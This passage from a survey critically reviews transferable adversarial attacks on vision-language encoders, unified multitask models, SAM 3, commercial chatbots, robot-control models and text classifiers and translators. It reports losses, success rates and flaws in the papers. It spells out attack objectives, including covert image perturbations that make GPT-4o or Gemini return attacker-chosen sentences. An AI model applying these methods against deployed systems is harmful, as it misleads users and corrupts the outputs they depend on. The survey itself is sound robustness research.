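Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity remaining on encoder i, so it is high for encoders that the perturbation has not yet fooled. nᵢ is the number of times the attack has used encoder i, and n is the total for all encoders. Suppose n is 1,000, encoder A has a remaining similarity of 0.8 after 50 uses, and encoder B has 0.3 after 5. Their values are 1.33 and 1.96, so the attack next uses B, which it has barely tested. If it had used both 50 times, it would choose A.

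None of the nine CLIP encoders in the main tests was in the pool. The table gives the average relative losses, with classification averaged over eight datasets:

| Source of the perturbation | Loss in classification | Loss in text retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 51.6% | 43.8% |
| 1 encoder | 48.4% | 42.3% |
| Pool of 16 | 69.2% | 63.7% |
| Pool of 32 | 73.6% | 70.1% |
| Pool of 64 | 75.6% | 71.8% |

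Huang and colleagues' own comparison suggests that the size of the pool matters far more than their rule for choosing encoders, although they credit the rule with most of the success. Picking encoders at random from the pool of 16 gave a loss of 66.9% in classification, only 2.3 points less than the full method and 18.5 points more than a single encoder. The saving in computation is clearer. Using one encoder per step took 0.3 GPU-days, compared with 8.0 for all 16, and the paper reports comparable success.

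The attack did not use the victims' weights, but some victims were closely related to models in the pool. One victim was a SigLIP model trained on the WebLI dataset, and the two larger pools contained another SigLIP model trained on the same data. The five OpenAI encoders are a harder test because no model in the pool was trained on OpenAI's private dataset.

The same perturbation also damaged chat systems, whose encoders were not in the pool either. These are the relative losses with the pool of 64, for captions of COCO photographs and for questions from the OK-VQA dataset:

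| System | Encoder | Loss in captioning | Loss in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 28.3% |
| LLaVA | OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP, ViT-G/14 | 64.1% | 53.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP, ViT-G/14 | 28.6% | 17.6% |

The four systems contain only two different encoders, so they are a limited test of transfer between encoders. The damage also depends on the rest of the system. BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 use the same type of encoder, but BLIP2 lost more than twice as much of its captioning score. The two systems have different language models, and they take images of different sizes, which meant stretching the perturbation by different amounts. An attacker who targets only the encoder can therefore still cause damage but can't predict how much.

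A targeted version moves the embedding towards a text the attacker chooses. Across the eight classification datasets, CLIP encoders matched an average of 80.4% of the altered images to that text. The effect on captions was much weaker, with average BLEU-4 scores between 11 and 18 against the chosen text. BLEU-4 measures shared word sequences, and an identical sentence scores 100. Huang and colleagues describe the responses as closely matching the target, but these averages do not support that. Similarly, Hu's X-shaped perturbations changed the classification as planned but never produced the planned caption.

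The ordinary L-infinity perturbation also largely failed against encoders with adversarial fine-tuning, though patches and perturbations that limit the L2 norm worked better.

### Adversarial transfer and reusable features

An encoder becomes popular because its features are useful for many tasks. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, argue that this usefulness is mathematically linked to adversarial transfer. Their measure of usefulness is how well a simple head g on the frozen source model f_S can predict the correct answers y for a new task:

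min over g of ‖ y − g(f_S(x)) ‖

The head is affine, meaning that it multiplies the features by a matrix and adds a constant.

They measure adversarial transfer from model 1 to model 2 with two numbers, both between 0 and 1. The first is the share of a direct attack's effect that a transferred attack achieves:

α₁ = average over images of ℓ( f₂(x), f₂(x + δ₁) ) / ℓ( f₂(x), f₂(x + δ₂) )

δ₁ and δ₂ are the strongest perturbations against models 1 and 2 within the same budget, and ℓ measures how far the output moves. The second number compares directions:

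α₂² = average over pairs of images x, z of cos( Δ₁(x), Δ₁(z) ) · cos( Δ₂(x), Δ₂(z) )

Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes that δ₁ causes in the outputs of the two models. α₂ is high if, when the outputs for different images move in similar directions in one model, they also do so in the other.

An example in the paper's appendix shows why α₁ is not enough. For x between −1 and 1, the target function is x², and the source is x² when x is positive and −x² when x is negative. The step that changes one function most always changes the other most, so α₁ is 1. But the outputs move in the same direction for positive x and in opposite directions for negative x. These cases cancel, so α₂ is 0. No affine head can turn the source into the target, even though every attack transfers perfectly.

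The main result connects transfer to usefulness in three steps. First, versions of α₁ and α₂ that include weaker attack directions as well as the strongest determine how closely an affine head can match the source's gradients to those of a model trained on the new task. Second, if the functions are smooth, closely matching gradients imply closely matching outputs and vice versa, though possibly on slightly different data. Third, if the model trained on the new task makes few errors, matching its outputs is nearly as good as matching the correct answers.

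The theory assumes very small perturbations, and the practical measures keep only the strongest attack direction. The experiments are also small. Liang and colleagues trained five image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and reused them for STL-10, another ten-class dataset. α₁ correlated negatively with the loss after reuse (−0.51), as predicted. The fully connected network was the least useful, with 28.3% accuracy, but its α₁ was slightly higher than that of two more useful networks.

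In a second experiment, they varied how closely the source's training data resembled the target's. Accuracy after reuse rose from 45% to 82%, but α₁ rose only from 0.31 to 0.36, and the correlation was −0.06. All the image and text experiments transfer between classification problems, so they don't test whether the link holds for detection, segmentation or depth estimation.

The theory offers one reason why X-Transfer might work on encoders it has never used, since CLIP models learn features for the same purpose. But attacks do not always transfer between encoders that are useful for the same task. iBOT and DINOv2 both support accurate linear classifiers, yet PGD examples built on iBOT barely affected DINOv2. This result is consistent with the theorem, because two encoders can separate the same classes without an affine map between their features, and the perturbations were larger than the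 theorem assumes. A developer therefore cannot tell from an encoder's usefulness alone how vulnerable it is to attacks built on another encoder.

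## Models that perform many tasks on request

Systems built on CLIP or DINOv2 each add their own components to a shared encoder. Unified models such as Florence-2, OFA and UnifiedIO-2 instead use the same weights for every task, and the instruction determines whether they produce a caption, a list of bounding boxes or a category name.

They can do this because they treat every answer as a sequence of tokens, the short units in which language models read and write. An image encoder turns the picture x into one set of tokens, and the instruction p becomes another. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each token yₜ according to the probabilities

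P( yₜ | x, p, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ )

A caption is a sequence of word tokens, and a detected object can be a category name followed by four tokens for the edges of its bounding box. Given a photograph of a cat on a sofa, the model might output "a cat asleep on a sofa" when asked for a caption and "cat" with four coordinates when asked to detect objects.

An attacker who posts an altered photograph online can't know whether a later user will ask a model for a caption or for bounding boxes, and each instruction requires the attacker to optimize a different loss.

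### From new prompts to new tasks

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, asked whether one altered image can mislead a model whatever the prompt, and called this cross-prompt transfer. In their main tests, the attacker wants the model to answer "unknown" to everything. The simplest attack optimises the image for one prompt, and a stronger version uses ten. Their own method, CroPA, also alters the ten prompts during the attack:

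min over δᵥ, max over δₜ of L( f(x + δᵥ, p + δₜ), T )

The loss L is low when the model f is likely to write the target text T. The attacker adjusts the image perturbation δᵥ to lower the loss, and adjusts the prompt perturbation δₜ, which is added to the numerical form of the prompt, to raise it. The image perturbation therefore has to work even as the prompts make the attack harder. The attacker then discards δₜ and tests the image with ordinary prompts.

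These are the success rates on OpenFlamingo with a budget of 16/255, counting only answers that match "unknown" exactly:

| Attack | General questions | Questions about the image | Classification | Captioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 24% | 39% | 21% | 5% |
| Ten prompts | 67% | 86% | 64% | 31% |
| CroPA | 92% | 98% | 70% | 34% |

CroPA's success rate also depended on the target text. In captioning, it was 62% when the target was "metaphor" and 17% when it was "not sure". Adding two example images to the prompt lowered the overall rate for the target "unknown" from 74% to 70%.

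All these figures are averages over images and prompts. The paper's title suggests that a single image can give the target answer under every prompt, but Luo and colleagues do not report how many images did. The attack also transferred poorly to other models. Success was near zero between models with very different architectures, and about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which are closely related but use different language models.

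Changing the prompt "Describe this picture" to "What does this picture show?" leaves the task and its correct answer the same, whereas asking for a box instead of a caption changes both. Luo's tests include both kinds of change, but the attack avoids much of the difficulty of switching tasks because it is designed to produce the same text each time. An attacker who wants a model to mistake a cat for a dog in every task needs a different false answer for each one, such as the word "dog" in a caption and a box labelled "dog" around the cat.

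### How CrossVLAD tests a false object

CrossVLAD tests this second kind of attack. *One Object, Multiple Lies* takes CrossVLAD's 3,000 images from COCO and gives each one a true category and a false one, using 79 such pairs, including cat to dog, car to bus and apple to orange. The chosen object fills between 10% and 50% of the image, is the only one of its category, and appears in at least three of the five human captions. The selection excludes images that already contain an object from a possible false category. GPT-4 then wrote a caption for each scene as if the false object had replaced the true one, and some of the attacks use these captions as targets.

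Besides the rule for captions described earlier, the benchmark has one for each of the other three tasks:

- In detection, the model must draw a box with the false label, and the box must have an IoU above 0.6 with the true object's box.
- In region categorisation, the model receives the object's box and must name the false category.
- In localisation, the model must find the false category, and its box must have an IoU above 0.6 with the true object's box.

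An attack counts as a joint success only if the same altered image meets all four rules.

Attacks are probably easier when the object is prominent or when the target category is similar to the original. In a further test on Florence-2, changes within a family, such as one animal to another, generally succeeded more often than changes between families, such as an animal to a kitchen item. *One Object, Multiple Lies* reports in its supplement that most of the failed changes between families still disrupted the original content. An attacker who wanted to cause any error, rather than a specific one, might therefore succeed more often than CrossVLAD's success rates suggest.

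### How CRAFT changes the object

CRAFT, the attack that comes with the benchmark, changes the image tokens that cover the object, without using a loss for any of the four tasks. The model uses these tokens whatever the instruction is.

CRAFT first finds those tokens. Suppose a model resizes a picture from 640 to 768 pixels wide and divides it into patches 32 pixels wide, which gives 24 columns. If the object runs from pixel 170 to pixel 310 in the original, its edges fall at 170 × 768 / (640 × 32) = 6.4 and 310 × 768 / (640 × 32) = 11.6 in patch widths. CRAFT rounds the first number down and the second up, so the region runs from 6 to 12 and contains the object's full width. It does the same for the height.

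The second step is to compute text embeddings for the false category and for the categories to avoid, which include the true one. CRAFT then compares the region's features F with these embeddings:

L = max( 0, sim(F, E_neg) − sim(F, E_pos) + τ )

E_pos is the embedding of the false category, E_neg represents the categories to avoid, and sim is cosine similarity. The margin τ is 0.9. If the region has a similarity of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.15 to "dog", the loss is 1.05. If the attack changes these to 0.10 and 0.50, the loss falls to 0.50. The loss reaches zero only when the similarity to "dog" exceeds the similarity to "cat" by at least 0.9, so the attack continues well after "dog" has become the better match.

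Finally, CRAFT changes the image with 100 steps of PGD, within a budget of 16/255. The printed formula adds the sign of the gradient at each step, which would raise this loss, so a working version must subtract it. CRAFT has only one loss, so it does not have to balance the gradients of different tasks.

### Success on one task and on all four

The table compares CRAFT with two other attacks. The caption attack makes the false caption more likely, and the image-matching attack moves the picture's features towards those of a generated picture of the false scene.

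| Model | Attack | Captioning | Detection | Region categorisation | Localisation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence-2 | Caption attack | 93.5% | 24.1% | 34.6% | 29.6% | 21.3% |
| Florence-2 | Image matching | 57.1% | 33.2% | 50.1% | 46.2% | 26.4% |
| Florence-2 | CRAFT | 76.5% | 56.5% | 84.9% | 64.9% | 47.1% |
| UnifiedIO-2 | Caption attack | 93.4% | 14.6% | 48.7% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
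| UnifiedIO-2 | CRAFT | 66.2% | 53.1% | 68.6% | 52.5% | 48.5% |
| OFA | Caption attack | 50.8% | 21.1% | 18.4% | 10.1% | 8.7% |
| OFA | CRAFT | 39.4% | 31.9% | 43.5% | 42.6% | 28.6% |

On Florence-2, the caption attack changed the caption as planned for 93.5% of images, but it fooled the model on all four tasks for only 21.3%. CRAFT did worse on captions but more than doubled the success rate across all four tasks at once, mainly because it did much better on the tasks where the caption attack was weakest.

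Attacks tend to succeed on the same images across tasks. If CRAFT's successes on Florence-2's four tasks were independent, it would fool all four on about 24% of images, half the observed rate. Of the images on which it fooled detection, 83% also fooled the other three tasks. Of the images on which the caption attack fooled captioning, only 23% also fooled the other three. A test of captions alone would therefore be weak evidence about the other tasks.

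Some of the paper's figures for UnifiedIO-2 are inconsistent. The paper reports that CRAFT fooled at least three tasks on 65.2% of images and all four on 48.5%, so it fooled exactly three on 16.7%. But the attack succeeded against detection on only 53.1% of images and against localisation on only 52.5%. Within the 65.2%, it must therefore have failed against detection on at least 12.1% of all images and against localisation on at least 12.7%. These failures fall on different images, since each image in this group has at most one, so they total at least 24.8%, which is more than 16.7%. If the other figures are correct, CRAFT fooled at least three tasks on at most 57.1% of images.

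CRAFT's lead is also smaller against a well-chosen single-task attack. An attack on Florence-2's region-categorisation loss reached a joint rate of 42.0%, five points behind CRAFT. An attack on the localisation loss reached just 15.3%, although it succeeded on its own task 73.6% of the time. *One Object, Multiple Lies* suggests that region categorisation shares more features with the other tasks. CRAFT beat the region-categorisation attack at region categorisation, by 84.9% to 70.3%, although the paper claims that each single-task attack is the best at its own task.

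Most of CRAFT's strength comes from using the object's location. When it used features from the whole image, its joint rate on Florence-2 was between 15.0% and 25.7%, depending on which categories it avoided. This is slightly below the rate of the image-matching attack, which doesn't use the object's location either. With the object's region and no categories to avoid, CRAFT reached 46.0%, almost the same as the full method. Boxes from a public detector, YOLOv10, gave a joint rate of 45%, so the attacker doesn't need a human to mark the object.

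### SAM 3 with points, boxes and phrases

SAM 3, Meta's segmentation model, produces only masks, but it accepts several kinds of request. A user can click a point, draw a box or type a phrase such as "yellow taxi", and the model can work on single images or video. Its encoder processes each image once, whatever the prompt. For a phrase, SAM 3 gives each candidate mask the score

sᵢ = σ(ℓᵢ) · σ(q)

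σ(ℓᵢ) is the probability that candidate i matches the phrase, and σ(q) is the probability that the image contains any match at all. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95, a candidate scores 0.86 and passes a threshold of 0.5. If an attack lowers the second probability to 0.5, the score falls to 0.45 and the mask disappears. Every other mask for that phrase loses the same proportion of its score.

In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a universal perturbation for phrase, point and box prompts, with a budget of 10/255. For each object, they prepared several prompts of each kind and selected the ones for which SAM 3 was most confident that the object was present. Their attack, AdvPCS, lowers the model's confidence for these prompts, which are the hardest to attack. It resembles CroPA, but uses prompts that a user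 could enter. For video, they added a loss that disrupts the memory SAM 3 uses to track objects between frames.

On images from the SA-Co dataset, with phrases as prompts, mIoU fell from 78.42% to 3.96%. This is an average over SAM 3, its successor SAM 3.1 and a smaller version called EfficientSAM3. SAM 3 by itself had these scores:

| Prompt | Dataset | Images, clean | Images, altered | Video, clean | Video, altered |
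|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | SA-Co | 87.54 | 0.07 | 68.48 | 0.00 |
| Point | YouTube-VOS | 74.17 | 0.09 | 85.29 | 6.29 |
| Point | DAVIS | 68.21 | 0.32 | 69.73 | 7.89 |
| Box | YouTube-VOS | 88.19 | 4.18 | 88.28 | 39.62 |
| Box | DAVIS | 87.98 | 3.95 | 88.14 | 41.13 |

One perturbation can disrupt all three kinds of prompt. But the attack used all three during optimisation, so this does not test transfer to a kind of prompt that the attacker left out.

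Zhou and colleagues suggest that the attack does the most damage when the prompt is a phrase because phrases depend more on meaning. The main results don't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the dataset, since they list phrases only for SA-Co, the dataset used to build the perturbations, and points and boxes only for other datasets. Further tests on SA-Co covered all three kinds of prompt, but they were meant to compare versions and settings of the attack. The paper's text also reports averages of 17.48% on YouTube-VOS and 25.90% on DAVIS as results for phrases, but the detailed results list them under points.

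In a second study, *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) do test a perturbation with a kind of prompt that was not used to make it. They first made a universal perturbation from 100 images and their matching phrases, with a budget of 8/255. The attack lowers the final scores, shrinks the masks, moves them away from their original positions and pushes the encoder's features away from their clean values. Over five datasets, it reduced the average mask AP, a score like mAP for masks, from 59.43 to 18.73. When they built the perturbation with a grid of points instead and tested it with phrases, the AP fell to 26.42 or 27.94, depending on the grid spacing, which is about 80% of the reduction from the phrase-based version.

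The attack may have carried over so well because one of its four terms changes encoder features that SAM 3 uses for every prompt. Removing that term weakened the attack more than removing any other. Attacking only the probability that the phrase has a match had very little effect, leaving an AP of 57.34.

The two studies report very different results for UAP-SAM2, an older attack that both adapted to SAM 3. In Zhou's tests, it left an average mIoU of 11.58% on images, while in Wang's it lowered the average AP only from 59.43 to 56.82. The studies used different metrics, training data and prompts, and Zhou's perturbation budget was slightly larger. The budget could matter a great deal, because Wang's own attack left an AP of 56.73 at 4/255 but 18.73 at 8/255. Neither study tests the other's method, so their results don't show which method is stronger.

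### From images to video and to SAM 3.1

Wang and colleagues applied their perturbation to SAM 3.1 without adjusting it. Average AP fell from 45.75 to 13.66, a loss of 70%, compared with 68% on SAM 3. The attacker did not use SAM 3.1's gradients, so the attack did transfer to another model. But it lost no effectiveness in transfer, which suggests that the two versions compute very similar features, and the result is weak evidence about segmentation models outside the SAM 3 family.

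They also tested the perturbation on video, which it had not been built for. They added it to the first 1, 7 or 14 frames of 15-frame clips and measured AP only on the remaining clean frames:

| Altered frames | Clean frames scored | AP with no attack | AP after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 47.45 | 43.45 |
| 7 | 8 | 48.26 | 42.95 |
| 14 | 1 | 53.94 | 43.58 |

The damage reaches later frames because SAM 3 carries information forward in its memory. The damage to these frames is between 8% and 19% of the score, far smaller than the damage to altered images. The test does not show how well SAM 3 segments the altered frames.

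Wang and colleagues call this "cross-task transfer", which is only partly justified. The phrase and the type of output stay the same, but the model must also follow each object from frame to frame, which a single image does not require. Switching between a box prompt and a phrase prompt is also closer to a change of task than rewording a phrase is. A box gives the object's position and leaves the model to find its outline, while a phrase also requires the model to recognise the object and find every example of it. Still, every output is a mask, and neither study shows what the perturbation would do to a caption or a depth map.

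Rewording the phrase did not protect SAM 3. Combining the results for four wordings, such as "a photo of" the object, left an AP of 2.03 under attack and lowered the clean score to 16.55. For video, a filter that discarded unstable masks cut the drop caused by 14 altered frames from 10.36 points to 1.11. However, it lowered the clean score so much that SAM 3 scored higher under attack without the filter (43.58) than with it (37.21).

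*DarkLLM* (2026) uses a language model to generate perturbations from written instructions, and reports that a single perturbation can compromise both CLIP and SAM, which produce quite different kinds of output. It presents this as evidence that models with different functions have common weaknesses. That would follow if the attack had used only one of the two models, but a perturbation optimised on both could combine two separate attacks.

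### Commercial multimodal models

CRAFT's results on Florence-2, UnifiedIO-2 and OFA all come from attackers with full access to the model under test. The only test without such access is a small trial in the supplement to *One Object, Multiple Lies*, which tested GPT-4V on cat pictures that CRAFT had altered using Florence-2. The supplement prints examples in which GPT-4V mistook the cats for dogs, but it gives no success rate and does not test the same pictures on all four tasks. It is unknown whether joint success transfers even between the three public models, although the benchmark's images and rules would suit that test well.

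Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested newer commercial models on two tasks. They altered images by at most 16 levels, using public encoders as surrogates, to make each model return a sentence of the attacker's choice. These are the success rates:

| Model | Captioning | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
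| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude-4.5 | 7% | 2% |

The attacks worked less precisely on captions than on answers to questions, although the success rates for the two tasks were similar. Another language model rated how closely each output matched the planned sentence, and any rating above 0.3 counted as a success. On GPT-4o, the average rating was 0.34 for captions and 0.82 for answers to questions. Each success rate comes from only 100 images, though a larger run with 1,000 images gave broadly similar rates, between 54.4% and 73.2%, for the three more vulnerable models.

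The two columns cannot be used to calculate a joint success rate, or even limits on one, because Ding and colleagues used different images and different target sentences for the two tasks. None of the tests on commercial models described here ran several tasks on the same altered image and counted how often all of them failed. Such a test would need only the existing attack and a second prompt for each image.

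### Robot-control models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. In this field, a "task" usually means a job, such as placing a bowl on a plate. Different jobs require different movements, but the output has the same form, so switching jobs is a smaller change than switching from captions to bounding boxes.

Much of the testing uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose four main suites contain ten tasks each. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) describes an adversarial patch that initially covers 5% of the camera image. The paper builds the patch using a version of the OpenVLA model trained for one suite, then measures how often 12 models fail when the patch is in view. The 12 models cover three architectures, with one version of each trained for each suite. Changing the suite therefore also changes the model's weights, a confound this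 design shares with many tests on vision models.

Other studies use one physical change to attack several tasks. *UniTexture* (2026) proposes adversarial textures that work across tasks, and argues that tests should include such lasting changes as well as attacks on one task. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a real-world test in which researchers placed a 3D-printed sphere with an adversarial texture and a radius of 3 centimetres near a two-armed robot. They tested two control models, RDT and Pi0, on five tasks. The paper states that success rates "dropped by 81.4% and 82.2%" compared with simulation, but it also calls similar figures for individual tasks (79% to 84%) transfer rates. The numbers may therefore be the share of the attack's simulated effect that remained in the real world, not the drop in the robot's success rate.

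Research on defences uses similar measurements. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) studies whether protection learned on some suites of tasks carries over to others. It runs each task 50 times and reports one success rate for each suite of 500 runs. That rate cannot show whether the same altered scene would make a model fail at several instructions.

None of these four robot studies reports how often the same altered input makes a robot fail all of several instructions. Camera images also change as soon as the robot moves, so two instructions share the same image only at the start. The nearest equivalent to CrossVLAD would be to keep the same starting scene and adversarial object, change only the instruction, and count the scenes in which the robot fails every task it can complete without the attack.

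## Text attacks that work across language tasks

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a few brightness levels without a viewer noticing. In text, however, readers generally notice a change to even one word or character, as Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They add that text has no standard measure of distance like the norms for images.

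Gradients still help the attacker, because a language model turns each word into a vector. To replace word wᵢ, the attacker searches the vocabulary for the word ŵ with the largest value of

(ŵ − wᵢ) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector of wᵢ. Suppose that vector is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.2, −0.5). A replacement at (1.5, −1) scores 0.6 and one at (0, 1) scores −0.7, so the attacker picks the first. The score only estimates the rise in loss, because swapping a word is a jump and not a small step.

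The replacement may also change the sentence's meaning. Michel and colleagues give the example of changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly". A translator that renders these two sentences differently has not made a mistake. With images, the perturbation budget usually ensures that the correct answer stays the same, but with text someone has to check that it does.

Language tasks also differ in what counts as failure. In *TextAttack* (2020), a software toolkit for such attacks, an attack on a classifier can aim to change the label. An attack on a translator can aim for an output that shares no words with the original output, or for one with the lowest possible BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences scored here from 0 to 1.

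Michel and colleagues propose a test for translation that takes both problems into account:

S = s_source + d_target

Here s_source is the similarity between the original and the altered source text, and d_target is the relative fall in the translation's score against a reference. The attack passes if S is above 1, meaning that the translation lost more of its meaning than the source did. They measured similarity with chrF, which compares sequences of characters and agreed with human judgements better than BLEU did. These are results for a Czech-to-English model:

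| Allowed replacements | Similarity of source texts | Relative fall in translation score | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Words with similar vectors | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Misspellings of the same word | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.07 |

Unrestricted replacement lowered the translation score most, but it fails the test because it damaged the source even more.

### How CEMA turns several tasks into one

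*Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents CEMA, an attack on several language tasks at once. The attacker sees only the victim model's outputs, without probabilities or gradients.

The attacker first submits 100 texts to the victim and records every output, such as a sentiment label, an emotion label and a Chinese translation. In the main experiments, these 100 texts come from the set that the attacker wants to alter. A public language model, mT5, converts each text x and each output y into a vector, and CEMA joins the vectors end to end:

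E = [ e(x), e(y¹), …, e(yᴺ) ]

A clustering algorithm then divides the 100 joined vectors into two groups. CEMA trains a substitute classifier, the counterpart of the surrogate in image attacks, to predict a text's group from the text alone. This leaves the attacker with a single two-way classification problem and full access to the model that solves it.

Wang and colleagues explain the idea with pictures of cats and birds. Making a model mistake a cat for a bird should change its answers in three tasks: deciding whether the animal is a mammal, whether it can fly and how many legs it has. They hope the two groups capture a similarly basic distinction between texts.

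Next, three existing attacks on text classifiers (HotFlip, FD and TextBugger) each alter the text to make the substitute change its answer. CEMA discards any candidate whose vector has a cosine similarity below 0.8 with the original's. To choose among the rest, it trains more substitutes, each on a random 80% of the 100 texts, and gives each candidate the score

number of substitutes fooled + drop in the probability of the original group

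The drop is less than 1, so it only breaks ties between candidates that fool the same number of substitutes. A candidate that fools four substitutes with a drop of 0.2 scores 4.2, while one that fools three with a drop of 0.9 scores 3.9. None of this requires further queries to the victim.

### Results on two, three and six tasks

The main tests used 2,210 film reviews from SST5, a dataset with five levels of sentiment, and 2,000 Twitter messages from Emotion, which covers six emotions. Each victim was a bundle of separate pretrained models, so the tasks shared no layers. Bundle A translated into Chinese and bundle B into French.

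| Texts | Victim | Sentiment attack success | Emotion attack success | Translation BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST5 | A | 73.6% | 62.3% | 0.14 |
| SST5 | B | 75.7% | 64.0% | 0.18 |
| Emotion | A | 80.8% | 65.4% | 0.15 |
| Emotion | B | 60.4% | 59.6% | 0.23 |

On every classifier, CEMA beat the best of eight single-task attacks by 15 to 34 points. It used 100 queries for the whole dataset, while each rival used thousands. In translation, it had the lowest BLEU in three of four cases. The paper's text reports a BLEU below 0.16 for CEMA, but this is true only of bundle A.

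A third bundle consisted of two commercial translators, Baidu's for French and Alibaba's for Chinese. Their BLEU scores under CEMA were between 0.15 and 0.35. In another test, Wang and colleagues used the Pokemon dataset to attack Google Translate, a summariser and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Google Translate's BLEU score was 0.29, the summary score fell by 47%, and the score for how well the image matched its text fell by 56%.

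The attack still worked when the 100 texts came from the other dataset, though less consistently. For Emotion texts and bundle A, the success rate fell from 80.8% to 66.4% on the sentiment task and from 65.4% to 36.0% on the emotion task.

Using only TextBugger, CEMA changed 50.4% of the sentiment labels that bundle A gave to film reviews. TextBugger changed 30.4% when applied directly to the same classifier with full access to it. This is odd, because attacking the classifier itself should work at least as well as attacking a substitute trained on 100 examples. One explanation is that CEMA makes larger edits. Full CEMA's texts had an average similarity of 0.934 to the originals, compared with 0.978 for direct TextBugger. The limit of 55 queries per text may also have stopped the direct attack early.

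Every task received the same altered text, but the paper scores each task separately and does not require them all to fail on the same text. The separate scores still put bounds on the joint success rate for the classifiers. On film reviews, the two classifiers in bundle A both failed on somewhere between 36% and 62% of texts. In a test with six tasks, the success rates on the four classifiers ranged from 62.8% to 75.9%, so the joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 62.8%. Translation cannot be included without a threshold for what counts as a failed translation.

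The success rates may also include trivial changes, such as moving a review from "positive" to "very positive". Film reviews in SST5 have no correct emotion label, so success on emotion classification presumably means only that the prediction changed.

### CT-GAT, an earlier generator

CT-GAT, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2023, learns to turn ordinary text into adversarial text. It is a sequence-to-sequence model, the type of network used to translate sentences, and it needs no substitute for the victim model. Its training pairs come from attacks on several tasks. If those attacks share patterns, such as misspelling the words that classifiers rely on most, CT-GAT can learn them and apply them to a task that was not in its training data.

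The training data came from *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on classifiers that detect abuse or sentiment. Both tasks assign a label to a text, so transfer between them is a smaller step than transfer from classification to translation.

CT-GAT did poorly in later comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested it on the classifiers in bundles A and B. It succeeded on 25% to 39% of texts, using about 21 to 38 queries per text. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested it on models that can give a text several emotion labels. On average, it removed only 9% to 17% of the original labels.

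These figures are weak evidence against CT-GAT's central claim. Both comparisons come from developers of competing attacks and test only sentiment and emotion. The follow-up also describes CT-GAT as attacking words with a pretrained BERT model, but CT-GAT is a sequence-to-sequence generator, which raises doubt about what the teams ran.

### Did the correct answer change?

An attack that changes a text's meaning can look like one that transfers across tasks. Suppose an attack turns "a bold performance" into "a cold performance". The sentiment label and the translation change, and the emotion label may change too. If all three change, the attack counts as a success on every task, even though each model answered correctly.

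CEMA may be especially prone to this. It groups emotional texts partly by their sentiment and emotion labels, so its two groups could easily be positive and negative. Pushing a text from one group to the other would then favor edits that change its sentiment. The follow-up method, TDOA, groups texts in the same way and explicitly targets the group furthest from the text's meaning. It first attacks the words whose removal most helps the attack. In the paper's example, "Mike hate this awful food", those words are "hate" and "awful". TDOA replaces them with synonyms, such as "abhor" for "hate", which should preserve the meaning if the synonyms are good.

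Wang and colleagues report no human ratings of CEMA's texts. They rely on the similarity threshold of 0.8 to keep the correct label unchanged, but two texts with similar vectors can have different correct labels. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that human raters can also miss a change in meaning, because they may call two sentences "similar" when only a few words differ. It recommends asking them whether the meaning is preserved.

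For TCAB, five workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts. The original label still held for 67.6% of the texts, with rates from 61.1% to 73.9% depending on the attack. One attack had replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". A generator trained on pairs of original and altered texts like these will learn to reverse meanings as well as to fool models, unless someone filters the pairs first.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) identifies one cause, which is that some attacks use a language model to choose words that fit the context. A word can fit and still reverse the meaning, as "superb" fits "the food was ___" as well as "awful" does.

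Other attacks preserve meaning much better. In *SemAttack* (2022), people labelled 93.9% of altered Yelp reviews correctly, about 2% below their result on clean reviews, though the sample had only 50 of each. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers changed words while watching a sentiment model's response, and found many substitutions that fooled the model and kept the meaning. So genuine adversarial texts exist, but it is still unclear what share of an attack's successes they make up.

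*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) estimates a "real" success rate, which counts an altered text only if human annotators also find that it kept its meaning. If CEMA's successes preserved the label as often as TCAB's texts, its 73.6% success rate on film reviews would fall to about 50%. The actual drop could be smaller, because HotFlip and FD, as CEMA uses them, alter characters, and readers easily understand most misspellings.

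### Translation scores and harmless edits

BLEU falls even when a translator handles an edit perfectly. Take a ten-word translation, and suppose the attacker swaps one source word so that only the fourth word of the translation changes, correctly. The new translation shares 9 of 10 single words with the old one, 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 runs of four. The usual BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares:

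(9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7)^¼ ≈ 0.66

If the eighth word also changes, no run of four words is left intact and the sentence scores 0. If the source text changes in the same places, Michel's S, computed with BLEU on both sides, is exactly 1 in both cases, so the test correctly counts neither edit as an attack.

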